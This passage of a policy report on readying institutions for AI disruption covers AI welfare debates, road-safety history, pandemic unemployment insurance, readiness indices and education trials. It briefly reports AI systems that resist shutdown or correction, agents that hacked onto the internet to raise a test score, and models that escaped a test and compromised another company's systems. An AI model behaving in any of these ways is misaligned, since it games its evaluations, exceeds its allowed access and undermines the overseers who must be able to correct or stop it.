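He worries mainly that an AI that believes it has rights might resist people who want to correct it or switch it off. After the ban, he said in a podcast interview that telling a model in training that its welfare matters makes it likely to be "extremely difficult to control", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*. But he would consider AI rights if he saw evidence of consciousness, Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*.

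The first objection is a good one, because what a model says about its feelings is weak evidence if its developer taught it what to say. But the same is true of a model trained to deny having feelings. Suleyman also accepts that the science of consciousness is unsettled, so his flat statement that AIs are not conscious is too confident.

The control argument is mostly about training, and a company could ban users from treating its model cruelly without telling the model anything about moral status. Suleyman describes about 1,200 AI agents that hacked their way onto the internet in 2026 to improve their test score, and asks readers to imagine that they had also believed they had rights. But he says they were pursuing the score, so the incident doesn't show whether such a belief would have made them behave worse. Smart predicts the opposite, that well-treated AI will be safer. Developers could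 test both predictions by training two copies of a model, only one of them with material about its welfare, and comparing how they respond to correction and shutdown.

A norm against cruelty to machines might also benefit people, if abusing machines makes people crueller to each other, but there is little evidence that it does. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues (2021) taught 22 children to say "bungo" when a chatbot spoke too slowly. Afterwards, 68% said it to a parent who spoke slowly, often as a joke, but only 18% said it to a researcher. Children can evidently carry a habit from a machine to a person, but whether they do depends partly on who the person is.

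### How people learned to live with the motor car

The car is a useful comparison for AI because it was dangerous, millions of people wanted one, and schools taught the public to live with it. *Fighting Traffic* (2008), by the historian Peter Norton, describes how American streets changed. Before the 1920s, people walked where they liked and children played in the road. If a car hit someone, the public tended to blame the driver. Cars killed more than 200,000 Americans during the 1920s, and cities put up monuments to the children who were killed.

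In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would limit cars to 25 miles an hour. The car industry campaigned against the proposal and voters rejected it. Motoring groups then worked to shift responsibility for safety onto pedestrians. They popularised the insult "jaywalker" (a "jay" was an ignorant country person), supplied newspapers with accident reports that often blamed pedestrians, and supported school lessons that taught children to keep out of the road. Los Angeles restricted where pedestrians could cross in 1925, and a national model ordinance soon followed.

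The norm changed within about a decade, partly because of teaching. But the lessons also taught the car industry's view of what streets were for. Norton may give the campaign too much credit, because the number of cars nearly tripled during the 1920s and walking in the road would have become less attractive anyway. His account still supports the Elon canvassing's warning about AI courses that AI companies write.

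Ian Roberts and Irene Kwan (2001) reviewed three trials of school driver education and found no evidence that it reduced crashes. One reason is that the training led students to get licences earlier. In the largest trial, which began in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s, researchers randomly assigned more than 16,000 high school students to a long course, a short course or none. About 87% of the trained students got a licence, compared with 84% of the others, so the training had to make each driver about 3% safer just to keep the total number of crashes the same.

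| Measure | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| School driver education | Three randomised trials | No clear reduction in crashes, and earlier licences |
| Courses for people who already drive | 24 trials | About 2% fewer people had crashes, which could be chance |
| Graduated licensing | Comparisons before and after new laws | Typically about 15% fewer crashes among 16-year-olds |
| Roundabouts | 24 American junctions before and after conversion | 76% fewer crashes with injuries |
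| Speed cameras | Comparisons before and after installation | 11–44% fewer fatal and serious crashes nearby |

The figures for existing drivers come from Katharine Ker and colleagues (2005), for graduated licensing from Kelly Russell and colleagues (2011), for roundabouts from Richard Retting and colleagues (2001) and for speed cameras from Cecilia Wilson and colleagues (2010).

The courses faced a stricter test than the other measures because only the courses were assigned at random. Cities often install cameras after an unusually bad year, and crashes would probably have fallen the next year without them. Retting and colleagues adjusted for this expected fall in their study of roundabouts. Graduated licensing, which makes new drivers start with restrictions such as no driving at night, may also postpone some crashes. Scott Masten and colleagues (2011) found that the strictest American programmes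 were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. Even so, the difference in results between the courses and the roundabouts is too large to dismiss.

Some driver training may work. In Nebraska, teenagers who skipped driver education were 16% more likely to crash in their first year than those who took it, though the families who chose the course may have been more careful. A randomised trial of more than 5,000 new drivers in California tested a 17-minute computer exercise in spotting hidden hazards. Crashes fell by about 23% among young men, with no benefit for young women. In Norway, compulsory practice on slippery roads was followed by more accidents among young men, probably because it made them overconfident. Some AI courses may also make people overconfident.

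Seat belts show how a law can create a norm that persuasion couldn't. In the early 1970s, Leon Robertson and colleagues showed professional television adverts for seat belts to households on one of two cable networks in the same area. After nine months, drivers from those households were no more likely to wear a belt than drivers from households on the other network. In 1983, before any state required it, only about 14% of Americans wore one. Belt use rose to about 90% over the next three decades, as states passed laws and police enforced them. Before people could be required to wear belts, the government had to make manufacturers install them. Federal researchers estimate that safer vehicles saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts.

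American traffic deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to under 1.5 a century later. Better medical care and changes to roads, vehicles and the law all played a part, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The record gives little reason to expect that public training alone would have achieved this.

AI is in some ways harder to learn to live with than cars, which change slowly, can't persuade their drivers of anything, and have crashes that are easy to count. But governments and companies can copy the measures that did the most for road safety. They can require spending limits and an off switch on every agent, give new users only limited powers at first, and investigate serious failures. A school that teaches teenagers to use AI should also check whether the course leads them to use it earlier and for riskier things, because that could cancel out whatever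 they learn about using it safely.

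## Making institutions ready

Institutional readiness is how well public bodies can detect a disruption, decide what to do, and deliver the response to the people affected in time to help. Governments need all three abilities to cope with AI. The same abilities helped make American roads safer, when public bodies counted crashes, legislatures passed laws on seat belts and licences, and police enforced them.

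Many contributors to the Elon University canvassing would prioritize preparing institutions over training individuals. Fernando Barrio, who teaches business and law in London, argues in Imagining the Digital Future's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience* that resilience must become "institutional, legal and collective" because personal strength doesn't give people a say over systems that others design.

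The delays at each stage add up:

$$\text{time until help arrives} = t_{\text{see}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{deliver}}$$

Suppose statisticians need six months to notice a wave of job losses, the legislature needs a year to pass a law, and the benefits agency needs three months to start paying. Help arrives after 21 months. Doubling the agency's speed would save six weeks, but passing the law beforehand, with benefits that start automatically, would save a year.

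Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects decision-making to be the bottleneck. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) argues that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. That forecast may be wrong, but a slow legislature is a good reason to pass laws early even if AI advances more gradually.

### Anthropic's three tiers

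Anthropic's economic policy framework for the United States, published in June 2026, begins with measures that the company wants in any scenario. AI companies and other firms would have to report how they use AI and how this affects their workforce. A small government unit would track AI through the economy, test whether institutions could absorb a shock, and warn Congress of problems. States would also modernise the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits. These measures would mostly improve monitoring and the delivery of benefits, and would not oblige Congress to act on the unit's warnings.

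The other proposals depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main response | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | About 5% | Investment accounts, eventually for every working-age adult | Wage insurance, easier licensing, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, better job matching |
| Recession-level | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically | Help for the hardest-hit industries, monthly payments to people without benefits |
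| Transformative | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support for much of the workforce | New taxes, and perhaps a basic income or a public fund that owns shares in AI |

Anthropic wants the investment accounts to start early because they grow slowly. At 6% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,340 after five years and $3,200 after twenty, so the accounts would do little for someone who loses a job soon. Licensing reform could help sooner. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and a displaced worker may need a new one to change occupation or work in another state.

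The monthly payments in the 10% tier would go to people whose unemployment benefits have run out and to new entrants to the workforce who have searched for some time without finding a job. Ordinary unemployment insurance excludes most new graduates, who may be among the first people AI affects.

Some of the early measures could do harm later. Wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff help only people who have a job, which makes sense if the disruption is temporary. If the demand for human work falls permanently, these measures tie income more closely to jobs just when people need income that doesn't depend on having a job. Anthropic therefore expects some of them to be phased out. Ending them could be hard, because the firms and workers who receive the money will lobby to keep it. It would be easier if the original law included an expiry date or a review.

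In the most severe tier, benefits would gradually converge on a common minimum instead of reflecting what each person used to earn. Governments would also need new revenue, because they tax wages more heavily than profits and wages would be a shrinking share of income. Anthropic lists possible sources, including taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but doesn't yet recommend any of them.

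A basic income is a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) recommends considering a link between the payment and total output or capital, since a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. For example, $12,000 a year is 20% of an average income of $60,000. If average income grew by 10% a year for a decade, the same payment would be less than 8% of it.

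A basic income also wouldn't change a firm's reasons for replacing people. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates keeps the savings, but its former workers spend less, which also hurts other firms. Firms therefore automate more than is good even for their combined profits. In the model, a tax on automation corrects this fully, retraining corrects it partly, and a basic income doesn't correct it at all.

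### The unemployment rate as a trigger

The unemployment rate is familiar and comes out every month, but it can move too fast for a policy with tiers. In the United States it rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April, which would have taken the country past the 10% tier in a single month. It also isn't always available. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 prevented that October's household survey, leaving the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948.

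With AI, the unemployment rate could instead move too late. Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment. Anthropic recommends watching wages and other figures, but doesn't say how much any of them would have to change to start a response.

The top tier has no number either. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% unemployment of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933, and lawmakers would have to choose. They would also have to decide whether the cause of the unemployment matters. A trigger for benefits can ignore it, because someone who loses a job in a banking crisis needs benefits as much as someone replaced by AI. But a special tax on AI companies would be hard to justify if AI had not caused the unemployment.

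### What OpenAI and the DeepMind Institute propose

OpenAI's April 2026 paper covers many of the same topics. According to The Decoder, OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund that would pay some of the proceeds of AI-driven growth directly to citizens, and higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and on companies' earnings from AI. OpenAI also wants access to AI treated as a basic requirement for taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity.

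The most useful idea for readiness in OpenAI's policy blueprint is automatic support. Unemployment benefits and wage insurance would expand when job losses from AI crossed a preset threshold, according to Particle News' *OpenAI releases policy blueprint urging robot taxes a public wealth fund and a four day workweek*. An anonymous critique, *Policy Analysis*, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify who would define the measures of displacement. This gap is serious because an employer can cut jobs for several reasons at once and may have a motive to blame AI or deny its role. Anthropic's unemployment thresholds are cruder but easier to put into law.

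Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026 to publish essays on AGI. Its directors are senior Google and DeepMind figures, although *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the essays are not Google's official view. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies on how much agency they give people, how well they protect welfare, whether governments could carry them out, and whether they would last across different scenarios.

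*Economic Policy for AGI*, a longer DeepMind paper with the same title, covers 24 policies and uses an automated method with multiple agents to evaluate them. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, which pays people who earn little:

$$\text{payment} = G - t \times \text{earnings}$$

Here $G$ is the payment to someone with no earnings and $t$ is the rate at which it shrinks as earnings rise. If $G$ is $12,000 and $t$ is 40%, someone earning $10,000 receives $8,000, and the payments stop at earnings of $30,000. The paper calls this part of a "least regret" strategy. Because the payments rise whenever earnings fall, nobody has to prove that AI was responsible or predict how bad the disruption will be. But the policy was evaluated automatically rather than in a trial, and a government would need up-to-date income records to pay people when they need the money.

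Economists outside the AI companies also favour measures that work in several scenarios, which is reassuring because these economists don't sell AI. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) analyse how different combinations of growth, inequality and job loss would affect American government debt, and conclude that policies suited to several scenarios would be especially valuable. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups the options into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

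### The companies' interests

All three companies make money from the technology whose effects they want governments to manage, and a plan that helps people adapt threatens them less than strict limits on what they can sell. In Goldman (2026), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment calls OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argues that its proposals require huge political effort and won't happen just because a company suggests them, and that OpenAI should use its lobbying and political money to advance them.

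Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thinks the paper improves on OpenAI's earlier ones. But he points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the largest donor to a political group that has campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that senators had heard most of these ideas by 2024 and that what is missing is a way to carry them out.

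OpenAI has since called on governments to require AI developers to secure their systems. It made this request in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, after its own models broke out of a test and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. This request weakens the charge that OpenAI opposes all regulation, though security rules cost it much less than a large tax on AI profits would.

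Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, adds $350 million of the company's own money, with $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for fellowships. That would be a lot for trials, but it is about 5% of the $6.4 billion it would cost to retrain a tenth of the most vulnerable American workers, so governments would have to pay for almost everything else. Anthropic also accepts that AI may make some of its proposals inadequate before anyone can implement them.

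In Goldman's article, the economist Lucia Velasco calls OpenAI "the most interested party" but thinks, sensibly, that its paper deserves attention as long as the discussion extends beyond the company that started it. Readers can judge each proposal on its evidence and the companies by which bills they support.

### American unemployment insurance in 2020

COVID-19 closed much of the US economy in spring 2020 and tested the country's ability to deliver benefits. New claims for unemployment insurance rose from fewer than 300,000 in the week ending 14 March to around six million two weeks later. The previous weekly record, from 1982, was 695,000.

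The problem was easy to see because states count claims every week. Congress also decided quickly, and on 27 March it added $600 a week to everyone's benefit, extended benefits by 13 weeks, and created a new programme for self-employed people and others the ordinary system excludes.

Delivery was much slower. Each state runs its own system, and some still used programs written decades earlier in COBOL, a language few younger programmers know. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 25 days to start paying the extra $600, 38 days to start the new programme and 50 days to start the extension. Those are the times to each state's first payment, so many people waited far longer. Florida had replaced its old system in 2013 for about $78 million, but state auditors had repeatedly reported faults in the new one, and it also failed under the load.

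A simple calculation shows why a short surge can cause a long delay:

$$\text{weeks to clear a backlog} = \frac{\text{claims waiting}}{\text{claims processed per week} - \text{new claims per week}}$$

Suppose an office can process 12,000 claims a week and normally receives 10,000. If it receives 110,000 in one week, 98,000 are left over. It can clear only 2,000 of them in each later week, so the backlog lasts almost a year. An office that could process 24,000 a week would clear its backlog in about six weeks. Doubling capacity cuts the delay by far more than half, but it means paying for staff or software that sit idle in normal years.

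Congress chose a flat $600 supplement largely because many states' old computers couldn't quickly calculate one based on each person's former pay. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. The flat payment kept many families afloat, but it cost more than replacing lost wages would have and was unfair to low-paid people who were still working.

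It also made fraud more profitable. Applicants to the new programme could at first certify their own eligibility without proof of earnings, and criminals used stolen identities to apply in several states. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, estimates that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11–15% of the total. The inspector general put all improper payments, including honest mistakes, at $191 billion or more. Checking every claim by hand would have stopped some of the fraud but made honest people wait even longer. A system that can check identities instantly avoids much of that trade-off, but a state has to build it before the emergency.

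The federal tax service did better. It began depositing one-off payments about two weeks after Congress approved them, because it already had many people's bank details and didn't require them to apply. It had more trouble reaching people who don't file tax returns.

Governments have repaired only part of the system since. In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion to prevent fraud, speed up payments and make access fairer, then took back half of it in 2023. The Labor Department cancelled some of the remaining grants in 2025. More states can now verify identities online or at post offices. The GAO added unemployment insurance to its list of high-risk programmes in 2022 and kept it there in 2025. Congress also didn't tie the extra benefits to the state of the economy. The $600 supplement expired at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%, because lawmakers had set that date in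 March.

Job losses from AI may come more slowly than those from a lockdown. That would make them easier for the computers to handle but harder to notice, and they could continue for longer than any emergency programme.

### Indices of AI readiness

Governments often cite international scores as evidence that they are prepared. The best-known ones measure different things:

- The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, covers 174 economies. It combines existing statistics on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. Singapore, Denmark and the United States came top.
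- Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Its 2024 index ranked 188 countries on 40 indicators, with the United States first.
- UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology doesn't rank countries. A national team answers questions about law, society, the economy, education and technology, and then recommends reforms in line with UNESCO's principles on AI ethics.

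A country can therefore come near the top of the Oxford Insights ranking because it has strong technology companies and a national AI strategy, even if its benefits office couldn't handle a surge of claims. The IMF's index is more relevant because it includes social protection. But none of the three directly measures how quickly a government would notice job losses or pay the people affected.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a high score on any of these indexes predicts a better response to a disruption from AI, and no large disruption has happened yet to test them on. Rich countries tend to score well, so a future test would also have to show that the index predicts more than national income does. Researchers could run a partial test now by checking whether countries that scored well in the 2019 Oxford Insights index paid emergency support faster in 2020.

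### How a health index did against COVID-19

Pandemic preparedness offers a much better test of the method. In October 2019, two months before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100 based on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, the strength of their health systems, and related matters. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th.

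The ranking soon looked wrong. The United States and Britain had some of the highest death rates among rich countries in 2020, while New Zealand and Vietnam had very few deaths. Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well OECD countries responded. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between the scores and how fast countries detected the virus or how many people died. Another early study, by Tess Aitken and colleagues (2020), found that countries with higher scores reported more cases and deaths.

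Those comparisons had two large flaws. Countries with weak health systems missed many deaths, so they looked more successful than they were. COVID-19 was also far more dangerous to old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries. Researchers can reduce the first problem by estimating excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. They can reduce the second by comparing each country's excess deaths with the number its age structure alone would predict.

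In the invented example below, COVID-19 in an average country kills 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 and 1,000 of every 100,000 people 65 or older.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 3% |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 | 180 | 40 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 | 180 | 160 |
| Deaths expected from age structure | 240 | 79 |
| Excess deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 2.0 |

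The younger country reported less than a quarter as many deaths per person but did much worse for its age structure.

Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made both corrections and found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, so they had an interest in the result, but the corrections are reasonable. The finding is still a correlation across countries, and the American death rate remained much higher than the country's first-place ranking would suggest.

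Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion. They examined 177 countries, also adjusting for factors such as age, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. That is also a correlation, but it fits the idea that a health agency's plan achieves little if people ignore its advice.

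The early studies were therefore too harsh on the index, which probably does measure something that saves lives. But it was a poor guide to how a particular country would do, which is what that country's government wants to know. An AI readiness index could fail in the same way. Early results might also mislead if countries with poor statistics appeared to have lost few jobs.

### The Year 2000 problem

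Successful preparation can look like a waste of money. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900 and miscalculated pensions, interest or expiry dates. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on the problem. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived.

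One explanation is that the repairs worked. Programmers found faults when they set the clocks on test systems forward to 2000, and some that they missed caused harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't discover the error for months.

The other explanation is that much of the work was unnecessary. The economist John Quiggin (2005) pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little of it also had few serious failures. If the danger had been as great as consultants claimed, they should have had far more. But they may have relied less on old computers, and many received corrected software from suppliers whose larger customers had demanded it.

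Both explanations are probably partly right. Fixing old payroll and banking systems was worthwhile, while checking every device with a chip in it probably wasn't. Nobody can calculate how much was wasted, because hardly anyone left comparable systems unrepaired to see what happened. A government preparing for AI could make such a comparison on a small scale. It could choose offices where a failure would do little harm and introduce a costly precaution in some of them before the others.

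The Year 2000 problem was also easier to prepare for than AGI. Everyone knew the date, engineers could reproduce the fault in advance, and the work had a clear end.

### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

Unless a plan specifies its trigger in advance, officials must make the hardest decision, when to act, during the emergency. In *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, Mills (2025) proposes an index of job disruption that would automatically start a tax on corporate equity, so that lawmakers could agree on the tax before anyone had to pay it. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm suggested a simpler trigger, which would start recession payments when the three-month average of the unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. Unemployment met this threshold in summer 2024 but no recession followed, so automatic payments should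 be easy to stop as well as start.

Officials should also rehearse the plan. In December 2019, South Korean health officials held an exercise about a mysterious pneumonia brought back from China, and by early February 2020 the country had approved a COVID-19 test. But a rehearsal helps only if someone fixes the faults it reveals. A 2016 exercise showed that Britain couldn't cope with a severe flu pandemic, and the official COVID-19 inquiry later found that the government had not acted on many of the lessons. For unemployment insurance, a useful rehearsal would send ten times the normal number of claims through a copy of the system, using test claims that include simulated fraud, and measure how long payment takes.

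The budget should fund the years without an emergency as well as the emergency itself, because software needs maintenance and trained staff who leave need to be replaced. A plan to pay benefits to a million people with no funding for processing their claims will probably repeat the delays of 2020.

Finally, someone must have the authority to act. In 1998 President Clinton put John Koskinen in charge of coordinating the federal work on the Year 2000 problem, so agencies and companies knew whom to call. In Crimson Contagion, an American pandemic exercise in 2019, officials were unsure which agency was in charge. A plan for AI should name the office that can start payments, hire temporary staff and share data between agencies, and cite the law that lets it do so. If the office needs a new law first, the plan's estimate of when help will arrive should include the time needed to pass it.

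## Testing whether a programme works

A rehearsal can show how long people would wait for an emergency payment. It is harder to tell whether a course has worked, because the people who took it might have changed anyway. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises evaluators to consider experiments first, because those running a digital programme can often control who gets it and when.

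Suppose a school district has written ten lessons to help 14-year-olds check AI's answers. It could test them in five steps:

1. State the behaviour the lessons should change. Here, pupils should reject more of an AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.
2. Choose a comparison. The district can draw lots to decide which classes have the lessons this year and which have them next year.
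3. Fix the outcome in advance. Before the first lesson, the district publishes the test it will use, the date and the method of analysis.
4. Test everyone some months later, without AI. Pupils need a printed set of AI answers to check, but no chatbot to help them.
5. Test again with answers from a newer model.

A random waiting list is easier to defend to parents than refusing some children the lessons. But the district has to finish testing before the children on the waiting list have had the lessons, because the comparison ends then. If it can't make anyone wait, it can open the lessons to everyone and send a personal invitation to a random half of families. Suppose the invitation raises attendance from 30% to 50%, and raises the average score of all the invited pupils, including those who stayed away, by 2 points. If pupils learned nothing from the invitation itself, the lessons added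 about 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points for those who came because of it.

### How evaluations go wrong

Self-rated confidence is a poor measure of whether an AI course works, because it can rise even if participants catch no more errors than before. An evaluation can detect this only if it also tests how well they catch errors.

Comparing volunteers with non-volunteers can make a useless course look good. A test beforehand would show whether the volunteers were already better at catching AI errors, but not whether they would have improved faster even without the course. Choosing at random which volunteers take the course solves both problems.

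Drop-outs can also make a course look better than it is, just as departures can for a pilot community. A warning sign is a final results table that covers far fewer people than the first. The usual remedy is "intention to treat" analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they started in, including people who quit. The *Evaluation glossary* of the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, describes this method.

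Some evaluations report results only for people who used a product as intended. *The 50 Percent Problem* (Riley, 2026) recounts Laurence Holt's argument that the published gains from educational software often apply only to the 5% of students who used it that way.

Researchers can also measure many things and report whichever one improved. With 20 unrelated outcomes and a course that does nothing, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The UK government's *Magenta Book Transparency Annex* describes running multiple tests to get a significant result as a form of "p-hacking". Readers can spot it by comparing the report with the plan published beforehand.

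The comparison group may get something very similar to the programme. In the EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*, a trial with 464 teachers, the comparison group could use any AI tool except Aila, the one being tested. The saving of 49 minutes a week is therefore the effect of adding Aila to teachers' existing habits, not the effect of AI on teachers who don't already use it. People also share what they learn. In the trial described in the EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, each college gets £100 if teachers who receive the guidance don't pass it on. Valdes Aspillaga's (2026) registration of the Sierra Leone trial of Gemini, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, says the same teachers taught both groups. This prevented the better teachers from all ending up in one group, but it allowed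 teachers to carry ideas from one class to another.

Testing people while they still have the AI is misleading if the programme aims to teach a lasting skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people in which AI improved performance at first. But people who lost access to it after about ten minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Such short experiments can't show how long the effect lasts.

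Finally, a lesson may depend on a tool that has since changed. A class that learned to spot invented references will do well on answers from the old model, but may do no better than the comparison class on a new model that makes subtler mistakes. To detect this, the district can put answers from both models in the follow-up test. Preparing the test takes more work as AI improves, because errors become rarer. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, someone has to check about 500 of its answers to find ten errors it actually made. The UK government guidance also tells evaluators to specify which model people used and how, so that readers can judge whether a result is out of date.

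### How many pupils a trial needs

Two groups of pupils will differ a little by chance even if the lessons do nothing. Researchers usually call a difference significant if a programme with no effect would produce one at least that large in no more than 5% of trials. Power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if the programme has the effect researchers are looking for. With 80% power, one trial in five would miss that effect.

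In standard deviations, the typical chance error in the difference between two groups of $n$ pupils is $\sqrt{2/n}$. The 5% rule requires a difference of at least 1.96 of these errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect $d$ equal to $2.8\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.2^2} = 392$$

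So a trial needs about 392 pupils in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

That assumes the district assigns pupils one at a time. If it assigns whole classes, it needs more, because classmates share a teacher and often resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of all the variation in scores that lies between classes. At 0, classmates are no more alike than any other pupils. At 1, everyone in a class gets the same score, and testing a second pupil adds nothing. For classes of $m$ pupils, the number needed is

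$$392 \times [1 + (m - 1)\rho] = 392 \times [1 + 24 \times 0.15] \approx 1{,}800$$

With 25 pupils per class and a correlation of 0.15, that means 73 classes in each group, or 146 in total. A manual by 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations, provides formulas for both kinds of trial and a free calculator.

| Change to the plan | Classes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 73 |
| 50 pupils per class | 66 |
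| A test beforehand that accounts for half the variation in final scores | 37 |
| Looking for an effect of 0.4 | 19 |
| Looking for an effect of 0.1 | 289 |

The trial mainly needs more classes, and doubling the number of pupils in each hardly helps. Testing pupils beforehand helps much more, provided the scores account for differences between classes as well as within them. By the same formula, a school that taught one class and left another alone could reliably detect only effects of about 1.7 standard deviations or more. Such a small trial can't show that the lessons work, but it is still useful for finding faults in them.

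Real trials can be even larger. In *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues (2026) tested an AI maths tutor with 10,369 pupils in 63 schools. In each school, some year groups used the tutor and others served as the comparison, so every school got the tutor for some of its pupils.

EEF (2019) rates its trials from zero to five padlocks. To earn five, a trial must use random assignment, include enough pupils to detect an effect size of 0.2, and lose no more than 10% of them. A trial's score is its lowest rating on these three criteria, so a large randomised trial that loses 35% of its pupils gets only two padlocks. Reviewers can then remove up to two padlocks for other problems, such as selective reporting.

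### Three English trials planned for 2027

In November 2026 the EEF invited secondary schools to join three randomised trials of generative AI, which will run in spring and summer 2027.

| Led by | Pupils | What researchers will compare | Test | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Ages 13–14, maths homework for six weeks | Gemini's Guided Learning mode; usual homework support | In class | Up to 51 |
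| Behavioural Insights Team | Ages 14–15, science revision | Guided mode of Copilot or Gemini; standard mode; no AI | Without AI, one to two weeks after a revision session | Up to 63 |
| University of Leeds and partners | Ages 13–14, biology | Learning with AI tools; learning without them | About three weeks later | Up to 20 |

Verian's trial comes closest to testing a decision that a maths department faces. But many pupils in the comparison group probably use chatbots for homework already. If the two groups score the same, the guided mode may be useless, or it may be only as good as whatever the others used at home. Verian could help distinguish these explanations by asking both groups what they used.

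The Behavioural Insights Team's trial can separate those explanations because it has three groups: guided mode, standard mode and no AI. Comparing the two modes shows what the guidance adds, and comparing standard mode with no AI shows whether an ordinary chatbot helps or harms. The Turkish maths trial had a similar design, but its tutor also had the correct answers, so nobody could tell whether the guidance or the answers mattered. The new trial tests a revision session, so it can't show what happens after months of regular use, when no adult is watching.

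The Leeds trial is the smallest of the three and the only one designed to examine whether pupils know when to hand a task to AI, the school version of appropriate reliance. If the researchers assigned whole schools, with ten schools and 1,000 pupils in each group and the same correlation of 0.15, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or larger. Assigning pupils or classes within each school would let them detect smaller effects.

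None of the three trials evaluates a course in AI literacy, and none will last long enough to detect a gradual loss of skill. In *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*, the EEF promises the first findings in 2027. That is quick for a school trial, but companies will probably have released newer models by then.

### Who pays, and what independence requires

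Schools can't rely on sellers for this evidence. In a pilot funded by England's Department for Education, a small number of educational technology companies submitted their evidence to trained reviewers between April 2025 and March 2026. The Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026) describes the method. Lucas's *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'* (2026) reports the pilot's finding that many companies make claims about their products, but that most of these claims are "impossible to substantiate". Some of the products may still work. But companies willing to submit their evidence probably had more of it than their competitors, so evidence for other products could be even weaker.

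Governments pay for much of the independent research. The EEF began in 2011 with £125 million from the Department for Education and received another £137 million in 2022, according to its *Maths-for-Life Further Appendices* (2026). It has set aside up to £2.5 million for research on how generative AI affects learning, including the three trials.

The EEF normally pays outside evaluators and reports the results of every project, according to its guide for evaluators (EEF, 2025). But it has ties to the companies. It announced $2.4 million from Google's charitable arm for a separate tool for teachers (*Grant from Google.org to support the effective use of generative AI*), and two of the three trials may use Google's Gemini. The Behavioural Insights Team wrote the Copilot guidance that it is now evaluating. These links do not show bias, but in such cases outsiders should be able to reanalyse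 the data.

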